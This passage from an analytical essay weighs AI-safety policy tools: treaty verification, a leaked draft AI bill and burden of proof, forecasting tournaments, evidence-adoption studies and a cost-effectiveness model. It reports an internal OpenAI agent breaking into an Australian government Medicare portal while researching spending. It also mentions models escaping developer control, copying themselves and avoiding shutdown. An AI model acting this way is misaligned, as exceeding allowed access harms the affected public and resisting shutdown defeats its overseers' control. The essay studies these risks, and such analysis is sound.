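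*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, finds that researchers have proposed many verification mechanisms but have said little about how to combine them so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Working that out seems a good use of research money even while no treaty is in sight, because whether an agreement is politically possible can depend on whether anyone could verify it, as the Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* points out.

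### When everyone knows about the cheating

If checks show that a country has broken the agreement, the others could cut off trade, resume the AI race, sabotage its data centres or go to war, but all of these would hurt them too. The country that cheated may reasonably guess that they will only complain. Resuming the race is the most believable threat, but it deters little if a six-month lead is enough to win.

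Inspections continue only while the inspected country consents or someone can penalize it for refusing. A year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the transparency process of New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States. Other countries didn't need better detectors to learn of the suspension, because Russia didn't hide it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three earlier arms treaties that had already been abandoned.

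Forethought suggests that sufficiently robust AI systems could enforce some treaty terms themselves. For instance, AI chips might stop working unless every party to the treaty regularly renewed their licence. That would address the commitment problem, because enforcement would not depend on anyone being willing to punish a violation after it happened. But each country would first have to accept the mechanism in its own machines, and it could later make chips without one. Forethought also warns that tools for making binding commitments could set off a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock humanity into choices it made too early.

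### A law that asks for more evidence than anyone has

Enforcement should be easier within a country than between countries, because courts and police can make promises binding. It still depends heavily on what a regulator must prove before it can act.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

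The journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would not have to defer to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

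The draft gives no percentage for "imminent". Suppose a judge wants at least a 75% chance of disaster, and a regulator initially gives a model a 20% chance of being dangerous. The available test flags 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it flags this model, the chance of danger rises to 60%, and the regulator still loses in court.

If the law instead requires the developer to show that the chance of danger is below 9%, the threshold at which the liable developer in the earlier example would release its model, then even a model that passes the same test can't be released, because passing lowers the chance only to 10%. The test makes no difference under either rule, since the model is sold under the first and kept off the market under the second whatever the result.

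| Rule | Chance of danger if the test flags the model | Chance of danger if the model passes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator must show at least 75% | 60% | 10% | Released either way |
| Developer must show less than 9% | 60% | 10% | Blocked either way |

A better test would matter whether the company must show that its model is safe or the regulator must show that it is unsafe, but the company's incentives differ. A company that can't sell its model without good evidence of safety will pay to produce that evidence. If the regulator carries the burden, the company benefits when the evidence stays weak, and it controls outsiders' access to the model. METR's reviewers, for example, saw only what Anthropic agreed to show them.

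Other parts of the draft could keep evidence scarce. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the company they were evaluating, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The rival FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would set standards for evaluators. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure and incident reporting, though the company has said this wording was "not precise enough" and says it will rewrite the provision.

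A demanding standard of evidence could protect companies from a government that might otherwise block models on thin evidence to punish those it disliked. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft with its own treatment by a capricious executive branch in mind, though he also credits it with good provisions on company security and on failures to contain a model. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), called the proposals "sensible policies". But because the science is still immature, a regulator could be right that a model is dangerous and still lack the proof the standard requires.

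The regulator's obstacle here is partly a lack of knowledge and partly a lack of power. It could act if it had stronger evidence or if the law set a lower standard of evidence. Congress could lower the standard by passing a single law, but nobody knows how long it will take to develop a reliable test for hidden misalignment.

### Three months in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The government learned of the breach in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

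| Period | Length | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it, by 12 August | At most 54 days | Better monitoring of agents, or of the portal |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September | At least 29 days | A duty to disclose |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 9 days | Faster handling inside the government |

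AI tools could have shortened the first and last periods. OpenAI found the breach by searching back through billions of agent runs, a task suited to software, and would have found it sooner if it had searched earlier. The email went to a public inbox that the agency checked once a day. An AI system could have read it within seconds and passed it on.

Tools for better reasoning would have helped little in the middle period, because OpenAI already knew about the breach and the government did not. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's Sam Altman in early September and that, according to Marles, Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI says it wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A law requiring notice within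 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by at least 26 days.

Australia now plans to legislate. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would be able to impose significant penalties on AI companies that don't notify the government "rapidly" of security incidents or don't allow independent checks of their models. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but said the next one might be more serious. The duty to report doesn't exist yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the government has accepted recommendations only to consider mandatory reporting, with no start date.

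### Tools that process information and rules that release it

Forecasters, fact-checkers and AI advisers process information their users can already get, whereas disclosure laws, inspections and whistleblower protections reveal information that someone is withholding.

Sealed hardware is somewhere in between, since the way it processes information makes the owner more willing to release it. An owner who fears leaks may agree to a test that reveals only a pass or fail, but one who fears failing the test has to be compelled.

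Disclosure rules also create a use for reasoning tools, because a regulator that received incident reports from every frontier developer would need help to read them, compare them and notice omissions. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people capable of testing models and investigating incidents. AI could make up for some of that shortage, provided the regulator didn't have to rely on a model made by the company under investigation.

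If a duty to disclose begins only when a company discovers an incident, it might discourage companies from doing reviews of old records like the one through which OpenAI found the Medicare breach. Australia is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model does harm and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The offence would make it harder for a company that had avoided checking its agents to use its ignorance as a defence.

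## Whether better information changes beliefs and decisions

When a company discloses a dangerous test result, officials still have to believe it and act on it. The evidence on whether information changes beliefs comes largely from people arguing about AI, while the best evidence on whether it changes decisions comes from city governments, many of which were deciding what letters to send.

### A tournament designed to change minds

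In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people, a mix of superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and debate over four months. Participants had an incentive to predict accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. If good arguments can lead well-informed people to agree, they should have done so under these conditions.

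*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that participants' views converged very little after they had exchanged millions of words. They disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

This gap doesn't matter for some decisions. Even 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths, and both groups still treated AI as a priority for additional resources. Learning which group was right therefore wouldn't change a funder's decision about whether to spend more on AI risk. It could change a more drastic decision, such as whether to pause AI development for a long time. If a pause were worthwhile only when the risk was above 1%, the experts' estimate would justify it but the superforecasters' wouldn't.

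#### Eight more weeks

One explanation was that people in a large tournament hadn't listened to each other properly. The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half not. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes their eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. The participants weren't a random sample. The unworried group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in its wider community suggested the experts who made up the worried group.

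| Median answer | Unworried group | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that beats people at over 95% of economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

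The worried group lowered its estimate by five points, but many participants didn't attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's case well.

As the lower rows of the table show, the groups agreed that very capable AI would probably arrive this century. They also nearly agreed about the chance of severe harm over a thousand years, where severe harm included large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. But their estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main influence on events differed by four centuries. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing.

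The two groups also had different habits of reasoning. The unworried group started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Fact-checking could not settle which starting point is better.

A reader of the institute's summary thought the result should trouble the worried side, because an argument that can't persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to overcome the general unreliability of long arguments about the future. This is a reasonable criticism, but those records come from questions that resolve within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 of the tournament's questions that had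 resolved by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. That gives an official no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

Experts who work with their opponents also fairly often change their beliefs only a little. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars from many fields about whether such a project had changed anyone's beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often gained a more precise idea of when it applied.

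### How far one finding can move a sceptic

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. They wanted most of these questions to resolve by 2030, so that people could learn from the answers before it was too late. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of participants by about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

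That sounds like a failure to find good questions, and the institute had hoped for better ones. But anyone who reasons consistently faces a limit on how far an expected finding can move them. Their estimate today has to be the average of what they would think after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they find each answer. It follows that

estimate after the finding ≤ estimate today / chance of the finding

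If a sceptic puts the risk at 0.12% and thinks there is a 20% chance that METR will report dangerous abilities, such a report could raise their estimate to 0.6% at most. It could raise the estimate to 12% only if the sceptic had thought the report no more than 1% likely. Only a finding that a sceptic considers very improbable can make them seriously worried, so people designing tests for sceptics should look for such findings.

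A worried person's probability estimate can fall much further, in principle to zero. But it would reach zero only if they believed that a catastrophe by 2100 was impossible unless the warning signs appeared by 2030, and hardly anyone believes that.

The limit applies to findings that people have already considered. An argument they have never thought of could change their estimates by any amount. People had many chances to hear such arguments in the tournament and its follow-up, with little effect. Real demonstrations of dangerous abilities may be more persuasive to the unworried group, who said they would respond to them. The worried group's best cruxes were more often about alignment research, so evidence gathered for one group may not persuade the other. Many popular debate topics, including AI's near-term economic effects, were poor cruxes for both groups.

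One crux, whether their own peers would change their minds, was informative for both groups. Being influenced by peers may be sensible, since they see evidence that one has missed. But it also means that a group can keep its view because each member is waiting for the others to change theirs. A regular public survey could help with that, even if it contained no new evidence about AI.

### What has moved since

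The institute now runs such a survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey repeats some questions, so it can show whether events change beliefs that debate could not.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from two surveys, one in the summer of 2025 and one in the spring of 2026, for the 264 experts and superforecasters who replied to both. They forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

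| Average forecast | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Gap between them | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The gap halved in nine months without an organised debate. The more sceptical group moved further, as we would hope if both groups were responding to the same news. Still, 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their first answer, and 11% moved down by more than a level. This gap is also much easier to close than the one in 2023, because the question was about importance rather than danger and the panel's experts are a broader group than the worried experts of that year.

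AI progress may also be outpacing the panel's forecasts. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters predicted results on a METR test of how long a software task AI can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and they expected it to reach about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached three hours and six minutes.

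Experts and superforecasters now give similar estimates for the nearer and smaller harms from AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%.

The panel's experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They put it at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. People will learn which is happening well before 2100, so the pace of progress could be a useful crux for these experts, though in 2023 progress in many particular capabilities had seemed a weak one.

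Some panelists gave lower estimates because they expected smaller disasters to provoke protective laws before anything so large could happen. The two groups in 2023 also differed largely over how well society would respond. If politicians take a low estimate as a reason to do nothing, it could prove too low, because the forecaster expected them to act. The panel gave only an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

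Beliefs can still change. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an earlier experiment in which conversations with an AI substantially and durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI answered each person's own reasons with evidence, and the paper's title reports that the effect holds even when people think the AI is human. An AI adviser might therefore correct a minister who had simply got a fact wrong. But much of the evidence about the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 has yet to be produced, whereas the evidence against a typical conspiracy theory already exists and only has to be found.

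### Mayors who learned that a policy works

A changed belief does little for AI safety if nobody acts on it. The cleanest experiment on whether people act on changed beliefs comes from Brazil. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations. They changed their beliefs when they heard the results, and gave more weight to studies with larger samples.

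In a second experiment, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. The mayors had the same powers and presumably the same aims as before, so ignorance had been the obstacle for roughly one municipality in ten. That makes it an epistemic bottleneck by the definition used here, and it was inexpensive to remove.

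However, it is hard to imagine conditions in which information would be more likely to change decisions, because the mayors lacked only knowledge. A letter costs very little and brings in money for the mayor's own government. Sending one gives no rival an advantage, and a disappointed mayor can stop. A frontier developer that learns its model is dangerous may have to give up revenue and let a competitor get ahead, mostly for the benefit of strangers. Like the racing developer in the earlier release example, it may lack a motive to act on what it learns.

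The result should carry over best to AI safety measures that are as easy to adopt as a tax letter. The Australian agency that checked its public inbox once a day, and so took longer to pass on OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, could have checked it more often with almost no burden on anyone. Officials might adopt many such precautions if somebody told them the precautions worked. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a company would delay a profitable model. High stakes could make leaders consider evidence more carefully than a mayor considers research on letters, which would give information more influence, but they also give opponents more reason to dispute the evidence.

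### Cities that already had the evidence

*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines what happens when a government already has the findings. It follows 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to things like letters and emails. The cities had tested the changes on their own residents, so they didn't have to rely on research done elsewhere.

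The cities adopted the tested change in only 27% of cases. The strength of the evidence predicted adoption poorly, and whether the city was already sending the message predicted it far better. Cities kept the change 67% of the time when the trial had altered an existing message, and 12% of the time when it had required a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues favour organisational inertia as the explanation. An improved version of the annual tax letter goes out next year by default, but someone has to remember to send a new letter.

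An organisation that ignores most of the advice it receives has little to gain from better advice. Suppose a city receives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and acts on 12% of them. It uses about 10 good ones. If all 100 were right, it would use 12. Attaching the original, imperfect recommendations to existing routines would raise the number of good ones used to about 54, if the 67% rate held for them as well. It might not, because nobody assigned the trials to old or new messages at random, and the old messages may have been the ones that mattered most to the city.

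Frontier developers have at least one suitable routine, the decision to release a model. The results of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra reached people who were already about to make that decision, and the company shelved the model. A forecast that AI may become uncontrollable in three years isn't tied to any particular decision, so people can worry about it without having to respond. Makers of epistemic tools should find out where people already make decisions and supply something they can use there.

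This comparison also has limits. City leaders don't worry much about the wording of a parking notice, so inertia could easily keep it unchanged. The leaders of an AI company do think about releases, and their companies change procedures far more often than cities do, so inertia should be weaker there and competition stronger. The American result probably applies more directly to a ministry that has never dealt with AI, and it suggests creating the routine first, for instance by requiring an official to respond in writing to each serious incident report.

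### What nearly $100 million of forecasting bought

Forecasting has received more money than any other tool promoted for better decisions, so it should offer the best evidence about whether such tools work. In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Abramovitch (2026) argues that the evidence is bad. He estimates that funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting.

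Abramovitch was the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year and has made money on such markets, so he would gain status if people thought forecasting was important. He mainly complains that forecasting's supporters started with a tool and went looking for problems, as blockchain enthusiasts did. Other causes supported by the same movement have gotten hens out of cages or saved people from malaria. He sees no comparable case in which a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision about something important.

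He also argues that if forecasts were so useful, funders would mostly pay for answers to important questions, but they have mostly paid for platforms and software. He thinks this is because forecasting is fun and has become part of the community's culture. It lets people feel that they are improving the world's reasoning when they have moved a market from 57% to 53%. When a commenter wanted more predictions on their own questions, he replied that asking three smart people would be more informative.

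Abramovitch tallied the total himself from a funder's records, and at least one item was wrong. Someone from the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, wrote that it had not received millions in grants and earned most of its income from clients who wanted help with decisions. Abramovitch accepted the correction. These clients are slight evidence against his argument, because they suggest that some decision-makers find forecasts worth buying.

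#### The institute's answer

The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute has replied to this. The institute has received tens of millions of dollars by Abramovitch's count, so its head is hardly neutral, but concedes a good deal. According to the reply, the institute has informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need more safeguards and has advised senior US national security officials, though most of the details are confidential.

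Outsiders can't check such claims, and an ineffective organisation could make them too. But a company that changed its safety policy because of a private forecast would often not say so, so the lack of public successes is only moderate evidence of failure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that useful forecasting would have produced a clear public success by now, and a 5% chance that useless forecasting would have appeared to produce one. Someone who was 50% confident that forecasting is useful and then saw no success should lower their confidence to about 34%.

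There is at least one public example of forecasts influencing a funder's decision. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament implied that AI would soon get top marks on most existing benchmarks, and that progress on those benchmarks would do little to settle disagreements about AI's impact. According to the chief executive, this was part of the reason Coefficient Giving invited proposals for better benchmarks, and the public invitation cites the tournament. But Coefficient Giving, under its old name, also funded the follow-up to that tournament, and a funder that already believes in forecasting is probably the easiest to convince.

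The reply's other public evidence is mainly citations in newspapers and in reports for policymakers, such as the International AI Safety Report. Citations show that people read the work, but an organisation can have good evidence without using it, as happened in the American cities. The chief executive compares the institute with think tanks and with public data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't settle whether any of them deserve more money.

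Advice that influences decisions could also make them worse. One reader doubted that the institute's advice had improved the companies' policies, and worried that superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk might have weakened the policies. The institute answered that its work on them had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists tend to agree.

The weaknesses the chief executive admits are more informative than the successes. Because forecasters have so often underestimated AI progress, the institute can't yet tell a government whose AI forecasts to trust. Decision-makers often find conditional forecasts the most helpful, but the institute has trouble fitting these forecasts to the choices decision-makers face. Numbers are also most useful alongside detailed research that explains them, which nobody has done for most important topics. The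 impact so far has been "far from the dream" the chief executive had for the field.

#### Numbers or habits

Another reply came from a grant investigator at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. The investigator agreed that people were more enthusiastic about forecasting than the evidence justified, and saw little use in making forecasts more precise, because no important institution would respond differently to a 63% forecast than to a 65% one. Similarly, in the threshold experiments described earlier, reducing uncertainty changed nothing until it had narrowed enough.

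This investigator valued the work that goes into a forecast. To produce one, a team has to ask a precise question, state its disagreements openly and split the problem into parts. When Founders Pledge considered paying for a forecasting practice at a security think tank, almost everyone the investigator consulted saw good forecasts as something like a by-product of those habits.

If most of the benefit of forecasting comes from the argument among staff, a ministry that buys a probability from an AI forecaster could miss that benefit. It would do better to have its staff write the question and their own estimates first, then use the AI's answer to find out where they disagree.

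The dispute is partly about what counts as forecasting. One commenter estimated that forecasting received about $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future, but only by including METR and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Including them makes forecasting look more influential but also increases its budget, so an advocate can't fairly count them as successes without also counting their cost.

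#### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving backed forecasting as a way to help officials and executives with unfamiliar, high-stakes choices. According to one commenter on Abramovitch's post, its Forecasting Fund gave away $15.9 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving says the fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, and that "key forecasting grants" continue through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

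The closure can't settle the argument, because the notice includes no assessment of what the grants achieved. Abramovitch was pleased by the closure but expected Coefficient Giving to keep spending at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027. Another commenter thought the grants would become more useful. Under a dedicated fund, a forecasting project had to be better than other forecasting projects. Forecasters who apply to an AI safety fund presumably have to compete with proposals for deception tests and treaty work, and explain what their project would add.

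### Cheap accuracy and who uses it

Abramovitch was mostly judging a period when good forecasts needed skilled people. The institute's chief executive expects AI to make forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster, and to let officials add confidential documents and ask the question they care about. AI forecasts are now close to accurate enough. Wilson gives the score of a team of the best bots against professional forecasters on Metaculus for each season in which they competed, where zero would be a draw.

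| Season | Bots' score per question against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The improvement was faster than expected, and nearly all of it came between mid-2025 and spring 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses up to May, projected that simple bots, which use one prompt and no elaborate software, would overtake the professionals around June 2027. The best bots have software that plans and checks their research, and the review found that this helps about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

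A buyer still has to choose carefully, because the typical AI forecaster is far worse than the best ones. A team made up of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08. Accuracy is also less useful where a good public estimate already exists. ForecastBench shows its contestants the current market price on many of its questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of them did worse than that price. None reliably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of contestants, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An official could have copied the market price on those questions without losing accuracy. AI forecasters should add most on questions without an active market, which include most of the ones that matter for AI policy.

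The standard set by professionals may also rise, since they can use AI too. The Metaculus review cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made human forecasts 24% to 28% more accurate. This is some of the more direct evidence that an epistemic tool improves its users' judgement, though the experiment didn't measure its effect on decisions.

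In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander describes asking an AI forecaster in July 2026 whether a new philanthropic project would help to halve the rate of colds in the United States by 2040. After five minutes, it gave a 7% chance and cited 212 sources. The forecast cost $8. A second company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody can score these answers until 2040, but a charity's donor could now get one in minutes.

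Use of forecasting systems has grown fastest among people who can profit directly from a forecast. One founder told Alexander that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. A more modest example from public life is Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), which publishes probabilities from three AI companies next to those of experts and the Metaculus community, with the reasoning behind them. Readers can compare the sources, but we can't tell from publication alone whether anyone made a different decision as a result.

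An economist who replied to Abramovitch is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in economic research. A similar trial in government would be very useful to funders. Ministries could receive AI forecasts for a random half of their upcoming decisions and record their intended choice before and after seeing them. If the forecasts never changed the choices, improving their accuracy would be a poor use of the next grant.

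Alexander is pessimistic about voters and politicians. Many bad policies survive although no honest expert supports them, so he doubts that adding an AI expert will make the difference. He also sees well-informed people repeat claims that they could have corrected by briefly consulting an ordinary AI model. He hopes that a run of impressive predictions might, over many years, make people more willing to rely on AI's judgement.

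His own reaction was an early test. He asked two AI forecasters for the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. People in his movement had recently put a lot of money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided the question was probably too unusual for the forecasters to answer well, noted that AI safety experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters on AI, and didn't give up hope. He admitted that this looked bad in an essay about other people's failure to listen.

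He may still have been right to carry on. A 1% chance of success can justify a large campaign if the treaty would be valuable enough and the chance would be lower without the campaign. To advise him, the forecaster would have had to estimate the chance with and without the campaign, which is a different question from the one he asked.

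## How to compare epistemic tools with other safety work

A forecaster or a fact-checker, like a campaign for a treaty, is worth funding only if it makes enough difference to justify its cost. Supporters and critics of epistemic tools often argue instead about whether knowledge is important, meaning that success would be much less likely without it. Knowledge can be important without being the binding constraint, which is the thing that would help most if improved. Even the binding constraint may not deserve the next dollar, because improving it may cost so much that a dollar would achieve more elsewhere.

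Suppose a hospital loses power one day in twenty and has surgeons for only half its operating theatres. The shortage of surgeons holds it back more, but buying a generator first might still be right, because it costs far less than hiring a dozen surgeons.

### A model with three factors

Suppose that AI turns out well only if three things are true. Somebody has a method for making powerful AI safe (a 30% chance), the people who decide are well informed (60%), and they have the motive and power to act on what they know (40%). If these are independent, the chance of success is

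0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 7.2%

The numbers and the costs in the table are invented. In the table, the same improvement costs three times as much for methods as for knowledge, and twice as much for motive and power as for knowledge.

| Factor raised by 0.1 | New chance of success | Gain (percentage points) | Cost | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 9.6% | 2.4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Informed decision-makers | 8.4% | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
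| Motive and power | 9.0% | 1.8 | 2 | 0.9 |

Success is impossible if knowledge, methods or power is zero. A step in methods would help most because methods are the weakest factor, and the gain from improving one factor is proportional to the product of the other two. But knowledge deserves the next dollar because a step there costs less. Knowledge would lose that priority if a step in methods cost less than twice as much as a step in knowledge, or if a step in power cost less than one and a half times as much.

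The comparison also depends on how much each factor increases. Adding 0.1 raises the method factor by a third, from 0.3 to 0.4, but raises the knowledge factor by only a sixth, from 0.6 to 0.7. If the same money raised any one factor by a tenth of its current value, the chance of success would rise from 7.2% to 7.9% in every case, so a funder would have no reason to prefer one option over another.

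Even if the next dollar should go to informing people, AI tools may not be the best way to spend it, because risk evaluations, journalism and conversations also inform people. One critic of forecasting within AI safety thinks people spend too much time on long forecasts and too little on meeting policymakers and planning for a sudden shift in political will.

#### When one factor can replace or improve another

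If any one of the factors were enough by itself, the chance of success would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 83%. Raising knowledge by 0.1 would then add 4.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the method and 2.8 for power. The strongest factor would be the best one to improve, because an improvement matters only when the other two fail. This version isn't realistic, since an informed minister with no safe method and no power achieves nothing.

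It is more plausible that a long pause could replace the method. Suppose that informed people with the motive and power to act could also call a pause, which has an independent 20% chance of lasting long enough. The chance of success is then

0.6 × 0.4 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 10.6%

A step in the method now gains 1.9 points, a step in knowledge 1.8 and a step in power 2.6.

Better knowledge might also improve the other two factors. A funder who can tell good alignment research from bad gets more methods for the same money, and voters who learn about a danger may give a regulator more power. If each 0.1 increase in knowledge also raised each of the other two factors by 0.03, that increase would gain 2.7 points.

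Power can also improve knowledge, since a regulator with a right of entry learns things that no adviser could find in public documents. If each 0.1 step in power also added 0.05 to knowledge, each step would gain about 2.6 points.

| Gain per unit of cost | Method | Knowledge | Motive and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success needs all three | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Any one is enough | 0.8 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
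| A pause can replace the method | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Knowledge improves the other two | 0.8 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Power improves knowledge | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Knowledge ranks first in four of the five rows, but it would rank first in only two if costs were equal, so its supporters need to show that it is cheap. The Brazilian mayors who started sending tax letters are good evidence that informing people can be cheap. But the nearly $100 million spent on forecasting, with few public successes, is some evidence that it can be expensive.

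### Neglected areas

The first money spent in an area usually achieves the most, because people start with the easiest good projects. A common rule of thumb is that each doubling of spending achieves about as much as the one before. The value of the next dollar is then proportional to the area's importance divided by current spending on it.

Suppose one area is three times as important as another but receives $300 million a year, compared with $20 million for the other. The next dollar does five times as much good in the less-funded area (1/20 against 3/300). If companies then start spending $80 million a year on that area's work, the advantage disappears.

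80,000 Hours thinks plenty of easy projects remain in epistemic tools because few people have worked on them. It is less excited about AI for healthcare and education, partly because the market already rewards that work. But an area can be small because people looked at it and found little worth funding, so neglect is only weak evidence of opportunity.

Dollars may also be the wrong measure for this comparison. Employees of AI companies are expected to give away billions, but a manager of a recently closed grant-making fund doubted that hours spent evaluating applications were the main limit on distributing the money well, and put more weight on the field's ability to notice underrated considerations and act on them. If the manager is right, there is an epistemic bottleneck within AI safety, though it is hard to say whether software could do much about it.

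### Five cruxes

People who accept this way of comparing options can still reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about the facts that determine the numbers.

#### How much time is left

*Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), an essay by a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, describes two schools of thought. People in the first expect AI to be as big as the industrial revolution or the internet without yet replacing everything people do. People in the second think AI able to destroy the world could be less than three years away. Vitalik has only medium confidence in any of this and thinks anyone more confident is crazy.

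AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario of how governments could slow AI down, says that companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. If every date in that range were equally likely, a tool that took three years to build and adopt would have a 78% chance of being ready in time. An institution that needed eight years to earn people's trust would have a 22% chance. Short timelines therefore favour methods that already work over slow projects of every kind, including new approaches to alignment.

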